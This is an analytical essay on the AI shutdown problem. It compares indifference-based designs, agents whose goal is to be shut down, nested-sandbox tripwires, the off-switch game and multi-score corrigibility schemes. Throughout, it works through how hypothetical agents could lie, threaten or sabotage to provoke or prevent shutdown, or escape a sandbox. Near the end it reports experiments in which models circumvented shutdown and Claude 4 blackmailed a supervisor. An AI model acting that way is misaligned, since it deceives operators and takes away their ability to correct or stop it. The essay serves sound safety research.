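Thorstad disputes that Thornley's First Theorem shows dangerous agents would be hard to shut down, though he does not dispute the proof. The theorem uses the agent's unconditional preference, the one it has before anyone asks it to do anything. Like Thorstad's dog on a walk, an agent may prefer something else once someone gives it an order.

Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. Suppose that carrying on is normally worth 10 points to the agent and shutting down is worth 0. After an urgent request, the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its work will end in a disaster worth −1,000 points. Carrying on is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the agent prefers to stop. By Thornley's theorem, the agent would now help to get the button pressed, but it had no reason to want the request.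 In the notation of conditional duties, this is O(q|p) without O(p).

Thornley could answer that an agent might act before anyone asks it to shut down. If it foresees a request that would end work worth 10 points, it might hide whatever would prompt the request. An agent that cares about the disaster would lose by doing this, because it would carry on without the warning that the request provides. Thorstad appeals here to work on the off-switch game, in which a machine treats a person's order as information about what is best. But an agent that does not care about the disaster has no use for the warning and gains by preventing the request. So this part of Thorstad's argument applies only to agents that already share people's view of what counts as a disaster, and people may need the button most when an agent does not share that view.

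Thorstad's other objection is to the third condition. He argues that an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent to button manipulation once somebody has asked it to shut down. Without that condition the proof fails, because a press after obstruction is no longer as good for the agent as a press after cooperation.

However, Thorstad concedes that such an agent may still be indifferent to manipulation when nobody has made a request. The stockroom agent invents the theft before the operator has asked for anything, so respect for requests would not stop it. A more general respect for human wishes might stop it if it included the operator's wish not to be deceived.

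Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, so only the half of the First Theorem about preventing a press of the shutdown button matters to him. His doubts that agents will resist shutdown are therefore not evidence that they will not seek it.

Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, and he gives two reasons not to rely on it:

- The dislike may be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block somebody's way to the button might still hide its conduct, argue misleadingly against a press, make threats, set up a decoy button or get other agents to help it.
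- It may be too weak. In use, the agent may find an opportunity far larger than any it met in training, and the dislike may not be enough to outweigh it.

The same could happen with provoked presses. An agent that has learned not to invent thefts might instead leave the door open for a real thief. By the Third Theorem, a patient agent may be willing to give up a good deal to find a method that its training did not cover.

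Thorstad thinks such training is necessary only for agents already inclined to cause a catastrophe, and he argues that an agent that sometimes disobeys is far from being one of these. He compares it to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. Thornley could accept this and still want a safeguard, because POST should work even if the agent's other preferences turn out badly, whereas Thorstad's agent behaves well because those preferences are good enough.

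### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's last objection is that POST makes agents perform worse. In his example, an agent in a grid with two coins has two steps, or five if it first presses the button that delays shutdown. It can collect one coin in two steps and both in five. An ordinary agent presses the button and takes both. A DReST agent does so only some of the time, and this wouldn't change if the longer trajectory offered a thousand coins. If the short trajectory is worth 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that chooses evenly between them gets a perfect score for usefulness but collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100.

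Thorstad compares a neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail, so you should keep it. This ignores that keeping the money makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can for each possible length of time before shutdown, but ignores its ability to change that length.

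Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. They reply with Thornley's argument that random choices between lengths arise when the agent can pick its shutdown time outright. When shutdown is uncertain, a neutral agent takes the probabilities as given and plans sensibly around them, much like an ordinary agent that is sure it cannot change them. The researchers still have to test whether such agents do their work well.

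Even then, some of the drawback would remain. Suppose a fault gives the stockroom agent a 50% chance of crashing at noon, and a repair would reduce this to 5%. The day is worth 5 points if the agent crashes and 10 if it doesn't, and the repair takes 1 point's worth of time. The repair raises the expected value of the day from 7.5 points to 8.75. But it leaves the agent with 4 points instead of 5 on a day with a crash, and 9 instead of 10 on a day without one, so a neutral agent leaves the fault alone. The rule that stops the agent from giving up points for a false alarm also stops it from giving up points to maintain itself, so the operator would have to make the repair or reward it separately.

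Whether this is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to interfere with shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructions to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In later tests by a team at Google DeepMind, explaining to three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance.

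Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, and the low rates that Biyani and colleagues found with verified requests fit this view. But the models in these tests had unfinished work and no reward for stopping, so any incentive they had was to avoid shutdown rather than to bring it about.

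## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

In Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem, a good agent neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson deliberately drop the second requirement. They propose building agents whose only final goal (the only thing they pursue for its own sake) is to be shut down. If such an agent became dangerous, it would use its new abilities to shut itself down.

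Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI agent the goal of being shut down. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment" because people do not share that goal, whereas most proposals for safe AI try to give the agent goals that match what people want. The agent can reach its goal easily, without first gathering money, computing power or influence. To get any work out of it, the designers have to put an obstacle between the agent and shutdown. They call this an unfriendly environment.

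Suppose the designers fear that an agent will learn to hack. They lock its shutdown button in a safe that the agent can open only by cracking cryptographic codes, and promise to open the safe once the agent has done enough work. The agent then has to work for its shutdown unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and presses the button without using the skill on anything else. Goldstein and Robinson give four examples of such barriers.

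| Ability the designers fear | Barrier between the agent and shutdown |
|---|---|
| Hacking | A safe locked with cryptographic codes |
| Using the internet | A website that holds the instructions for shutting down |
| Escaping from a room, in the case of a robot | A locked door, with the button on the other side |
| Disobeying people | An order not to shut down |

The last barrier is the weakest because people can withdraw an order. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that this barrier gives the agent a reason to manipulate people into letting it stop.

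An agent that works in exchange for shutdown must also expect people to shut it down as promised, and the more useful it is, the more tempted they will be to delay. Conitzer describes an alternative that requires no promise, in which the agent has a secondary goal of being helpful and pursues it when it cannot shut down. Negative rewards, which make an agent seek death, have a similar effect, because an agent that cannot die still prefers doing its work well to doing it badly.

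### What the goal is meant to make easier

Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages for their proposal. The first concerns training. Nobody knows how to define human flourishing precisely enough to reward it, but designers could define shutdown as the agent's use of computing power falling below some threshold. They could then train the agent in an environment with a shutdown button and give it a large reward for each press. The same goal would suit an agent that makes paperclips and one that manages a business.

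Soares and colleagues doubted that shutdown is easy to define for an agent that has begun to act in the world. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, letting go of the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building might keep parts of the agent running for days. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent that regarded every copy of itself as part of itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that every copy had stopped.

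Training may also instill a slightly different goal. An agent might come to value pressing the button itself, and then disable the mechanism behind it so that it can keep pressing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent confuses the value of reaching a goal with the value of getting closer to it. If the robot in the locked room learned to value standing at the open door because shutdown came next, it might stay there indefinitely instead of going through.

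The second advantage is that an agent whose goal is to shut down can't keep acting once it has succeeded. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to count them again and make more, until it competes with people for resources. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. They also argue, borrowing from Descartes, that an agent can't wrongly believe it has shut down, because anything that thinks can be sure that it exists.

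An agent that feared a failed shutdown might still try first to take power away from anyone who could interfere. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people would probably resist this, so the agent would do better to press the shutdown button. If people noticed what it was doing, they could also let it shut down at once. This answer is convincing for an agent that people could block, but an agent much stronger than people would risk little by taking precautions first.

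The length of the shutdown also matters. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might set up defenses against being permanently disabled in the meantime. Goldstein and Robinson think that an agent seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. But it would have a reason to stop people from switching it on again. An operator who restarts the stockroom agent every morning also could not reward it with a nightly shutdown if it wanted a permanent one.

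Goldstein and Robinson think the third advantage may be the biggest. A tripwire is a mechanism that stops a system when it crosses some line. Designers ordinarily have to specify the line and watch for the crossing, and a capable agent may look for a way around it. A shutdown-seeking agent instead wants to trigger the tripwire. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* had already suggested that an agent with negative rewards could serve as a tripwire without anyone having to specify a forbidden act. It also warned that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

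The tripwire does not catch an agent that only pretended to want shutdown during testing, or one whose goal changes later. The barriers may also encourage the agent to learn the skills that the designers fear, since those skills would get it past them. Goldstein and Robinson reply that hacking is useful for almost any goal, so other agents would have much the same reason to learn it and would put it to worse use.

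### The objection, premise by premise

The main objection comes from Soares and colleagues' warning that an agent that values shutdown too highly may do deliberate harm to bring it about. Applied to a shutdown-seeking agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent prefers being shut down to anything else.
2. It can't shut itself down, but people can.
3. People shut an agent down when it does something alarming or harmful.
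4. The agent knows this, and can alarm or harm people more quickly or reliably than it can earn a shutdown by working.
5. So it alarms or harms them.

Premise 1 is the proposal itself. Premise 2 is false if the agent can shut itself down, since it then has no reason to involve anyone else. But such an agent would shut itself down before doing any work, so designers who want work done have to make premise 2 true.

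They can't easily give up premise 3 either. An operator who refused to press the button for a misbehaving agent would remove the incentive to misbehave, but would also leave a harmful agent running.

Premise 4 depends on the agent's opportunities. An agent with some other goal risks being shut down if it makes threats. If it threatened to ruin the stock unless the firm bought it more computers, the operator could shut it down, and it would get no computers. But being shut down would achieve a shutdown-seeking agent's goal. If such an agent doubts that the operator will believe a threat, it has no reason to stop at threatening, because it has no other goal that causing harm would set back. Misaddressing a parcel might only lead to a complaint, whereas turning on the sprinklers over the stock would probably get the agent shut down within minutes.

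### Making misbehavior the slower way out

The objection could be that manipulative agents might be unsafe, or that people might shut them down so often that they are of little use. Goldstein and Robinson consider both readings and regard them as examples of a wider problem, that designers may build the unfriendly environment badly. In their example, an agent that makes pictures produces disturbing images to get itself shut down. The designers lose an agent, learn something and change the environment before trying again.

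One change they suggest is to shut down misbehaving agents slowly. The operator reduces the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can't manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown, then switches it off completely later. The agent may then judge that working is a better way to get shut down than misbehaving.

A hypothetical example shows how much this depends on detection. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 points to the stockroom agent and loses a tenth of its remaining value with each hour of waiting. If the agent works honestly, the operator shuts it down after eight hours as promised, which is worth 43 points at the start of the day. If the agent invents a theft, there is a 90% chance that the operator shuts it down after one hour. Otherwise, the agent goes back to work and the operator shuts it down after eight hours. The lie is worth about 85 points.

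If the operator recognizes every lie, a slow shutdown that lasts beyond the eighth hour makes honest work the better choice. But if the operator recognizes only half of the successful lies, the other half still bring a quick shutdown. Lying is then worth at least 44.8 points, more than the 43 for honest work, so the agent lies even if getting caught means it is never shut down.

A more patient agent is easier to deter because it is more willing to wait for its reward. If shutdown loses only 1% of its value per hour, honest work is worth 92 points, and the agent stops lying once lies the operator recognizes delay its shutdown to the sixteenth hour. Patience had the opposite effect on the earlier agents, making them more willing to invest in manipulation.

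Slow shutdown also has to fit the way the agent's goal defines shutdown. If the goal is for the agent's computing power to fall below a threshold, the designers must keep a misbehaving agent just above that threshold, but an agent that has learned the goal loosely may be satisfied with being nearly off. An agent might also choose a kind of harm that forces people to act quickly, such as starting a fire, because the fire crew might cut the power to the whole building.

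The plan to fail and try again assumes that the first failure is mild. Disturbing pictures do little damage, but an agent that expects people to ignore a small offense has a reason to start with a large one. Its goal doesn't limit the harm it does, so how safely it fails depends on what it is able to damage.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that the objection would be decisive only if someone showed that no effective environment is possible, which they doubt anyone could easily do. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to continue the research, but someone about to switch on a particular agent needs evidence that its environment works. Goldstein and Robinson also hope that shutdown-seeking agents people have already checked could help design environments for new ones.

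If manipulation merely makes the agents less useful, Goldstein and Robinson treat the lost work as a "safety tax". A high tax might lead some firms to build more dangerous agents instead. To avoid this, developers could use shutdown-seeking agents only to test their methods, and later deploy agents with ordinary goals. The deployed agents would then have no tripwire and, unlike the test agents, would usually have a reason to avoid shutdown.

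### An easy exit behind a weak barrier

Conitzer works out the tripwire in more detail. The agent sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to keep a program away from the rest of the machine and the network. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, and the inner one just strong enough that an agent able to break out of it would begin to worry them. They place a simple, fast and reliable off switch between the two. The agent communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages.

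The designers tell the agent all this and give it a primary goal of shutting itself down with that switch and a secondary goal of helping people. A weak agent fails to get out of the inner sandbox, so it helps people instead. A stronger one gets out and switches itself off, so it has no need to attack the outer sandbox.

Each dangerous ability should open the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could set up a public web page and shut the agent down as soon as it causes a single visit. An agent that gained access to the web, or could persuade somebody to visit the page, could get itself shut down immediately. For manipulation more generally, Conitzer suggests puzzles that test how well the agent understands what people believe and want. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating a person.

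An agent might spend all its time on the puzzles and neglect its work. Conitzer expects that designers can make giving up the better choice before long, and recommends puzzles that an agent either solves right away or never solves. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 20% chance of being able to solve a puzzle and, if it is able, a 90% chance of solving it within an hour. After an hour without success, the chance that it is able to solve the puzzle has fallen to about 2.4%, so it may as well work on the parcels instead.

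Conitzer also gives an informal proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous agent. It describes each agent by a list of its ability levels, and makes four assumptions about every dangerous list:

- Some list with lower levels throughout is already enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- People will first test an agent whose levels lie between those two lists.
- That agent will immediately escape and press the switch.
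- People will then stop building stronger agents.

Anyone who created a dangerous agent would first have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and by the last assumption they would have stopped there. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Conitzer presents it mainly to show how much has to go right.

People might break the last assumption by strengthening the inner sandbox a little after every shutdown so they can get the work done. The second fails if abilities improve in a sudden jump. The third fails if the agent delays shutting down, and training it to complete every objective might lead it to finish its secondary task first, perhaps by making major changes in the world. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, a model called Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request but postponed shutting down because it had not yet submitted a fix it had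 finished. Conitzer also considers an agent that keeps running to help similar AIs shut down. Under some theories of rational choice, its decision to help would be good evidence that the others will help it.

The first assumption is the hardest to reconcile with the stockroom. An agent can invent a theft by writing one alarming sentence, and the operator is already prepared to press the button for a good reason. Getting the operator to press it is much easier than getting someone to hand over a password, and may be easier than solving any puzzle about other minds. Conitzer's rule is that if an agent can manipulate people from inside the inner sandbox, the sandbox is too strong. But a sandbox weak enough to release every agent that could raise a false alarm would release almost any agent that can write, and none of those agents would stay to send out parcels.

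### Compared with a reward for stopping on command

Rewarding any shutdown avoids some of the difficulties of rewarding only shutdown on command. Designers don't have to match the reward to the value of the agent's work, and Goldstein and Robinson expect that match to be much harder to train than a simple wish to stop. An agent that can reach its switch also doesn't need to wait for an order. Conitzer points out that a method that relies on orders works only if people can judge when an agent should stop and act on that judgment, and they may be tempted to keep a profitable agent running.

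When only people can reach the switch, an agent whose sole goal is to be shut down has an incentive to provoke them. This incentive is harder to remove than one created by a bonus for obeying. Designers can make that bonus smaller, though the agent may then disobey. Cutting the shutdown reward from 100 points to 1 changes nothing, because the agent values nothing else, including its work. A secondary goal would give it something to lose, but if that goal outweighed an early shutdown, the agent might no longer seek shutdown when it became dangerous.

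Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the agent may also resist attempts to remove its goal of being shut down, since without that goal it would be less likely to be shut down. An operator could therefore stop a faulty agent but might have trouble repairing it.

A shutdown-seeking agent might also build helpers to finish its work sooner. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make these shutdown-seeking too, because it would face the same risks from a badly designed helper as people face from a badly designed AI. That gives it a reason to control its helpers while it still needs them. Once it has achieved its goal of being shut down, it has no further interest in whether they stop.

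## Manipulating the person who gives the order

A shutdown-seeking agent that can't reach its own switch has to influence whoever can, and so does an agent that earns a compliance bonus. In the earlier examples, the operator was little more than a pair of probabilities: a 0.1 chance of a press on an ordinary day and 0.9 after an invented theft. But operators press for reasons. They compare what may happen if the agent carries on with what they lose by stopping it, and an agent can influence that comparison in several ways:

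- It can deceive the operator, for example by reporting a theft that never happened.
- It can withhold information, such as the log entry that would explain an odd but harmless payment.
- It can threaten to wipe the customer records unless the operator stops it by noon.
- It can misbehave, by really starting to wire the firm's money abroad.

An operator who stops an agent because it is doing harm is making the right decision. A safeguard that only protects operators from false beliefs would therefore not cover an agent that misbehaves in order to be stopped.

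### The off-switch game

An agent that wanted what the operator wants might have no use for any of these methods. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study such an agent. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind, which is worth *U* to the person, while switching off is worth 0. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

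1. It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can tell the person what it plans and wait. The person then either switches it off, for 0, or lets it go ahead, for *U*.

Suppose the stockroom agent plans to rearrange the shelves. There is an 80% chance that this is worth 10 points to the operator and a 20% chance that it blocks a fire exit, which is worth −30 points. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2 points. If the agent waits, the operator allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 8 points.

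Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, the robot never does better by avoiding the switch. Waiting beats the next best option by the smaller of two amounts:

E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0).

The first is what the robot gains over switching itself off, here 8 points, and the second is what it gains over acting at once, here 6. Both are positive as long as the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad.

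Waiting benefits the robot only because the person's decision is correlated with the value of the plan. If lightning might strike the robot while it waited, with the same probability for good and bad plans, waiting would be worth between 0 and 2 points, and the robot would do better to act at once.

The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident in its plan. At 99% confidence that the shelves plan is good, it gains only 0.3 points by waiting. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person might decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

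In their model, an imperfect person lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β (beta) means more mistakes. The table applies this formula to the shelves.

| Operator | Stops the good plan | Allows the bad plan | Value of waiting | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 8.0 | Wait |
| β = 10 | 27% | 5% | 5.6 | Wait |
| β = 100 | 48% | 43% | 1.6 | Act without asking |

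### Why a faked order is worth nothing to this agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not let their robot fake an order, but their game can easily include this. Suppose the stockroom agent can invent a theft. Nine times in ten, the operator panics and switches the agent off, whatever the shelves plan is worth. Otherwise, the operator ignores the story and judges the plan as usual. Lying is then worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points, compared with 8 for waiting.

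After an honest press, the agent knows that the plan was bad. But once the agent has lied, the operator would probably press whether or not the plan was good, so a press lowers the chance that it is good only from 80% to 78%. The agent has learned almost nothing and has probably lost a good plan. If it already thought stopping was best, it could have switched itself off without involving anyone.

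This agent also obeys without a compliance bonus, so the designers can avoid the incentive that a bonus creates. If they do add one, the argument can fail. With a bonus of *b* for each obeyed press, waiting honestly is worth 8 + 0.2*b* and lying is worth 0.8 + 0.92*b*. Lying is better once *b* exceeds 10, the value of the plan when it is good. The agent's uncertainty about the operator's values therefore keeps it honest only when the bonus is small.

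The agent has a reason to give people honest warnings and no reason to raise false alarms, and this result doesn't require a definition of deceit. Telling the operator about the fire exit makes them more likely to press only when pressing would be right. With the careless operator in the last row of the table, a clear explanation could raise the value of waiting from 1.6 points to as much as 8.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to a person and an assistant who each see only part of the situation. It proves that giving either of them more information can't lower the payoff they share, provided both then choose as well as possible. Under that condition, the assistant can't gain by keeping the person less informed. However, more information can make the assistant defer less. The assistant can always defer if the person sees everything it sees, but if it knows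 something the person doesn't, it may do better to act without asking.

An agent that wants the best for its operator might still lie if it doesn't expect the operator to believe the truth. Suppose it finds a crack in a rack, which will collapse unless someone cuts the power to the whole stockroom. The agent can't cut the power itself. A collapse is worth −30 points. If reporting the crack gets the operator to cut the power 60% of the time, honesty has an expected value of −12. If a made-up story about a theft works 90% of the time, lying has an expected value of −3. The argument above doesn't deter this agent, because it already knows that the power should go off and isn't looking for information.

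An agent can also manipulate an order and still learn from it what the person wants, if it knows how the manipulation changed the order. In an example from *Human Control*, a person prefers one of three options, and manipulation makes them name the next option in the list. An agent that expects this can work backwards to the option the person really wanted. It expects to score more than the 2/3 of a point it would get by leaving the person alone, so it manipulates them. But if the manipulation affects the person differently than the agent expected, the result is −2/3. An agent that left the person alone and did as they said would get 2/3 whether or not its expectation about manipulation was right.

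### When the agent has the wrong values

The information argument assumes that the truth about what people want is among the possibilities the agent considers. The argument fails in Carey's game, where one system in ten has a sign error. Such a system values the risky action at 2 or 54 points and prefers it whatever the person advises, so the information in an order has no value to it.

Without a reward for stopping, the faulty system has no reason to fake an order either. That changes if the designers offer it a bonus for compliance. To make it stop even when it expects 54 points, they would have to offer more than 54, say 55. They don't know which systems are faulty, so a sound system gets the same offer. A sound system earns 2 points or 1 by following advice, an average of 1.5, so it would gain 53.5 points from an order to stop. The faulty system expects an average of 28 points from the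 risky action, so it would gain 27. The bonus therefore gives both a strong reason to provoke the order, although the sound one had none before.

Carey did not try this rule but considered a system that shuts down automatically when told to. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system heads for the risky one. A sound system earns 1 point and a faulty one is stopped at 0, so the average is 0.9 and the game is worth playing. Automatic shutdown needs no bonus, so it creates no reason to provoke an order. As in Carey's other cases, though, a faulty system will avoid the place where people give the order if it can.

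A system might also check its own understanding before it ever disobeys an order. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that it follow every order for a trial period, test how well its model predicts those orders, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey objects that the check relies on the same faulty understanding it is meant to test. A system that can't tell shutting down from some worse action would count each order to shut down as an order for that action. Its predictions would look perfect, and after the trial period it could ignore every real order to shut down.

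Carey therefore wants the shutdown mechanism to be a small, simple module that engineers can verify separately. It should work even if the rest of the system has large errors, and the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it.

### Obeying every order and still failing

Even a perfect shutdown mechanism leaves the agent free to influence the decision to use it. *Human Control* gives an example with an agent that uses utility indifference. Its operator wants it shut down half the time and, if left alone, asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. Manipulating the operator increases the agent's ordinary reward and sometimes stops the operator from asking. The agent therefore manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever they say. Sometimes it keeps running when the operator would have wanted it off, which is worth −4 to them. The operator gets −1/4 on average, whereas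 shutting the agent down would have given them 0. Causal indifference, which removes any gain from influencing the request itself, leads to the same behavior.

This is why a shutdown instructable agent must be cautious and ensure vigilance, as well as be obedient. Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever their information implies that continuing is worse for them than stopping. Caution means that if the agent is shut down, the human's expected utility is at least 0, a neutral result. Obedience and vigilance must both hold with probability 1, and obedience must hold even for requests that would not arise in the normal course of events.

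Together, the three requirements guarantee that the agent won't leave the person worse off than the neutral level. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is at least neutral. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never switch it off.

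An agent could instead work out what people want and ignore their orders. *Human Control* gives the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has correctly inferred when the user is better off without it. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the same chatbot would leave them with a utility of −1. The paper proves that, in general, only obedient agents that ensure vigilance still serve a person well after a change of mind, provided the change doesn't itself make them less vigilant.

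However, vigilance only requires a person to ask for shutdown whenever it is necessary, so someone who always asks also counts as vigilant. The stockroom agent's invented theft can therefore satisfy the whole definition. The operator asks for shutdown, the agent stops, and the agent also counts as cautious if the firm regards a lost day as a neutral result. Minor misbehavior could satisfy the definition in the same way. The paper was mainly concerned with agents that use threats, deception or silence to avoid shutdown.

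Requiring the person to ask only when stopping looks better would not solve this, because stopping does look better to someone who has heard about the theft. The definition would also need a condition on how the person got their information. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisors could debate a plan's merits in front of the person, and that tools for inspecting an agent's internal workings could help detect lies. Those measures would expose false alarms as well as false reassurance.

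### Paying for readiness to stop

Two recent designs reward an agent for being ready to stop, whether or not anyone then stops it. Hudson's corrigibility transformation gives a small bonus for choosing to accept updates, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* rewards proposing an action and waiting for a reply.

Hudson's formal definition compares the real world with one in which some or all proper update signals have no effect on the agent's goal. A goal is corrigible if the same actions are best in both. The stockroom agent should therefore behave the same way whether its stop button works or somebody has secretly disconnected it. An agent that invents a theft only to get the button pressed would have no reason to do so if the button were disconnected, so the definition rules out that lie. It also rules out any effort made only to prevent a press.

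The transformation doesn't rule out lies that would benefit the agent even if the button did nothing, such as a lie that gets it extra staff. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation secures only one of Carey and Everitt's three requirements, obedience, and leaves the other two, vigilance and caution, to the original goal. The designers would have to build honesty into that goal. They also have to decide which update signals are proper, and the definition doesn't treat a button press as improper just because the operator was deceived.

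*Core Safety Values* deals with influence on the person more directly. It restates Soares and colleagues' requirement that an agent must not seek to press its shutdown button or cause someone else to press it. It then gives the agent five separate scores, from most to least important:

1. **Deference:** the agent gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
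2. **Access to the switch:** it loses points if its move changes the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** it gets +1 if everything it says is true, given the state of the world and what it has observed, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** it loses points for changing what could be achieved afterwards, compared with doing nothing.
5. **Task:** it gets whatever its ordinary work is worth, up to a fixed limit.

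The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that a lower score can't make up for a violation higher on the list. For example, suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10, and the smallest possible impact penalty is half a point. Weights of 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1 then satisfy the paper's conditions. A lie lowers the total by 120 points, while the task score can change it by at most 20. Even if the designers included a compliance bonus in the task score, the agent would not lie to earn it, provided the task score stayed between −10 and 10.

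The design handles other kinds of influence less well. The truthfulness score does not make the agent warn the operator about the fire exit, because staying silent is not lying. It also does not stop the agent from truthfully proposing a plan so bad that the operator shuts the agent down. The agent would have a reason to do this if its task score were higher after a shutdown, and the impact penalty would then have to prevent it.

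The impact penalty is supposed to cover any change in the probability of a button press. But its formula uses the highest probability that any behavior of the agent's surroundings could produce. For an operator sitting beside a working button, that probability is 1 with or without a false alarm, so the alarm would not be penalized. If the designers used the actual probability instead, the penalty would apply to the false alarm but would also discourage an honest warning.

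The paper also considers an agent that has learned its scores imperfectly. With the weights above, if the agent plans perfectly and never misjudges its total by more than 0.1 points, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most 12.8%. If it can be wrong by a full point, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Wider gaps between the weights would lower the limit but also magnify mistakes about the heavily weighted scores. The proof that people benefit from the agent assumes vigilance, so the operator must still recognize when to stop it.

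### What experiments with language models have measured

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to disclose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The stockroom agent could make a similar threat to cause a shutdown instead of preventing one.

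In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with the math problems, a plain request to allow shutdown nearly eliminated resistance in GPT-5 and o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Thorstad reports that the rate fell only to 67% when the experimenters explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the current task. It fell to 2% when they said that this instruction took priority over all others.

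Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in an environment where others had reported resistance to shutdown. The team concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when the prompt stated that complying with shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when they were told that a more capable system would replace them.

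None of these models had a reward to gain from being shut down, so the success of clearer instructions does not show that instructions would restrain a model that had one. Hudson's small grid agents are closer to that case, since some learned to seek updates when a large reward followed.

To test a language model for the same behavior, experimenters would have to reward it for stopping on command and let its behavior affect whether the command is given. For example, they could give the model a simulated operator who reads its messages and can inspect its work, then vary the reward for stopping from zero to well above the value of the task and compare how often the operator orders it to stop. They would also have to check each alarm against what the model had done, because it could earn the reward through a false report, real sabotage or an honest warning, and only the honest warning would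 be desirable.
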